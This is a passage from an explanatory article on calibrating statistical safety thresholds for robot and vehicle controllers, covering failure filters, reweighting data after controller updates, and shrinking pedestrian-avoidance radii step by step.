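The second threshold cut failures by a third but required far more interventions. Seo and colleagues say that their version had the lowest failure rate, but the simpler measure had a slightly lower one. The advantage of u is instead that the robot finished its task much more often. One run in five still ended in failure, although the filter accounted for both recorded failures and unfamiliar situations.

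They also tried a filter that learned only from successful runs and treated everything else as unfamiliar. It failed in 28% of runs, barely better than the filter without a second threshold. So recordings of failures were still useful in this task, even when the filter could detect unfamiliar situations.

On a real arm playing the block game Jenga, the researchers replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. Fewer towers fell with the second threshold than with the filter for known failures alone. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee covers only one component of the filter, that the robot has to start in a familiar and safe state, and that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

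### Recalibrating after the controller changes

Engineers usually retrain a controller because it fails too often, and the update changes which failures remain. Suppose the shelf robot's new controller no longer clips shelves on right-hand turns, which caused most of the 39 unsafe runs. The old threshold was then calibrated mainly on failures that no longer happen. The remaining failures may have been rare before the update, and the update may have introduced new ones.

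The straightforward remedy is to record new runs, but this takes longer with a better controller. If only one run in a hundred is unsafe, collecting 19 unsafe runs requires about 1,900 runs in total, and collecting the 59 needed for the stronger guarantee requires about 5,900. Feldman and colleagues suggest that future work could reuse the old examples by giving them different weights.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use weights of this kind to limit how often a new controller causes harm, rather than how often an alarm misses it. Their method needs data from an older controller that is known to be safe enough, and the exact probability that each controller would choose each action.

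For example, suppose the old controller passes close to a shelf in 10% of runs and wide of it in the other 90%. The robot scrapes the shelf in 20% of close passes and 1% of wide ones, which is 2.9% of runs overall. The new controller saves time by passing close in 60% of runs. That is six times as often as the old one, so each recorded close pass counts six times, and each wide pass counts 0.4/0.9 times, or about 0.44. The weighted scrape rate is 12.4%, which estimates the new controller's scrape rate without running it.

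If the company tolerates scrapes in 5% of runs, the new controller is too risky unmodified. Prinster and colleagues therefore limit how much more often it may choose an action than the old controller did. If the limit is twice as often, the robot could pass close in at most 20% of runs, which would give a scrape rate of 4.8%. At run time, the program draws proposed actions and rejects some of them at random so that the mix of actions stays within the limit.

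The limit is hard to choose from a small amount of data. If engineers estimated the risk for many limits and took the loosest one that looked safe, they would tend to pick one whose risk they had underestimated by chance. Prinster and colleagues start with the old controller's behaviour and loosen the limit step by step, requiring every setting along the way to pass, with an extra allowance for the unknown next case. This guarantees that the expected harm stays within the user's tolerance, even if harm does not rise steadily as the limit loosens.

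The guarantee assumes that the surroundings respond to each action as they did before, so it covers a change in the controller but not a change in the surroundings, such as a new glass door. The method also cannot assess an action that the old controller never took. Many robot controllers always give the same command in the same state, so their recordings provide no evidence about any other command in that state. Long runs are also a problem because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for its actions. If the new controller were 1.1 times as likely to choose each of 50 actions, that run would count about 117 times, and a few recordings could dominate the estimate.

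Prinster and colleagues tested the method on answering medical questions, choosing which data to collect next, and designing biological molecules, but not on robots. They report that it kept risk within the chosen limits, and that a moderate limit could improve results in molecular design because the program wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not be made.

### When an update changes how people behave

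Unlike the shelves in the shelf example, people react to how the controller behaves. If a car drives more boldly, pedestrians may hang back or step aside, and recordings of how they behaved around the old controller then no longer apply. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by making each update small enough to bound its effect.

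Their car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of everything within a radius r of the prediction. The first radius is deliberately large. After driving with it many times, the engineers measure how far pedestrians really strayed from the prediction and calculate a radius q that is sufficient for the current plan. A smaller radius lets the car take a shorter route, but the new route may change what pedestrians do. The next radius must therefore satisfy

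r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r_old|

where κ limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift for each metre of change in the radius. When q is smaller than the old radius, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ)

Suppose the old radius is 2 metres, q is 1.1 metres and κ is 0.5. The new radius is 2.1/1.5, or 1.4 metres. The cut of 0.6 metres could move pedestrians by up to 0.3 metres, and 1.1 + 0.3 is 1.4. If q stayed the same, the next radius would be 1.2 metres. Engineers who ignored the pedestrians' reaction would go straight to 1.1 metres and might find that pedestrians no longer behaved as they had in the data.

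In the experiments, each update came with 95% confidence that the car would be safe in at least 90% of runs. The confidence applies to each update separately, so up to one calibration in 20 could be expected to fall short. With Hoeffding's inequality, this guarantee requires at least 150 runs per update. The exact binomial calculation used for the shelf robot would require 29.

The method assumes that engineers start with a known safe radius and a formula for safety, such as a minimum distance, so it does not learn a constraint from labels. They also need a limit on how strongly people react to the car, which is hard to establish for real pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues estimate such limits from data in some cases, but the proof requires the true limits.

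In a simulation with one pedestrian and 1,000 runs per update, the radius shrank to about 0.78 and stayed there, and both safety and the accuracy of the predicted region met the 90% target throughout. Without the allowance for the pedestrian's reaction, the pedestrian hardly ever stayed inside the predicted region during the first few updates. A threshold calibrated once and never updated had the same problem throughout. The guarantee depends on the pedestrian staying inside the region, although leaving it does not necessarily mean a collision.

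In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. Every run was safe with all four methods compared, including those without an allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so this test cannot show that the allowance was necessary. The researchers also set κ to 0.6, although their proof that the radius settles requires a value below one third.

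Engineers cannot apply this allowance to a learned alarm just by lowering its threshold a little after each update, because a new controller changes both how high the danger score rises in an unsafe run and which runs become unsafe. A limit on the first change does not limit the second. For the shelf robot's alarm, a new set of labelled failures is still the most dependable basis for a new threshold.
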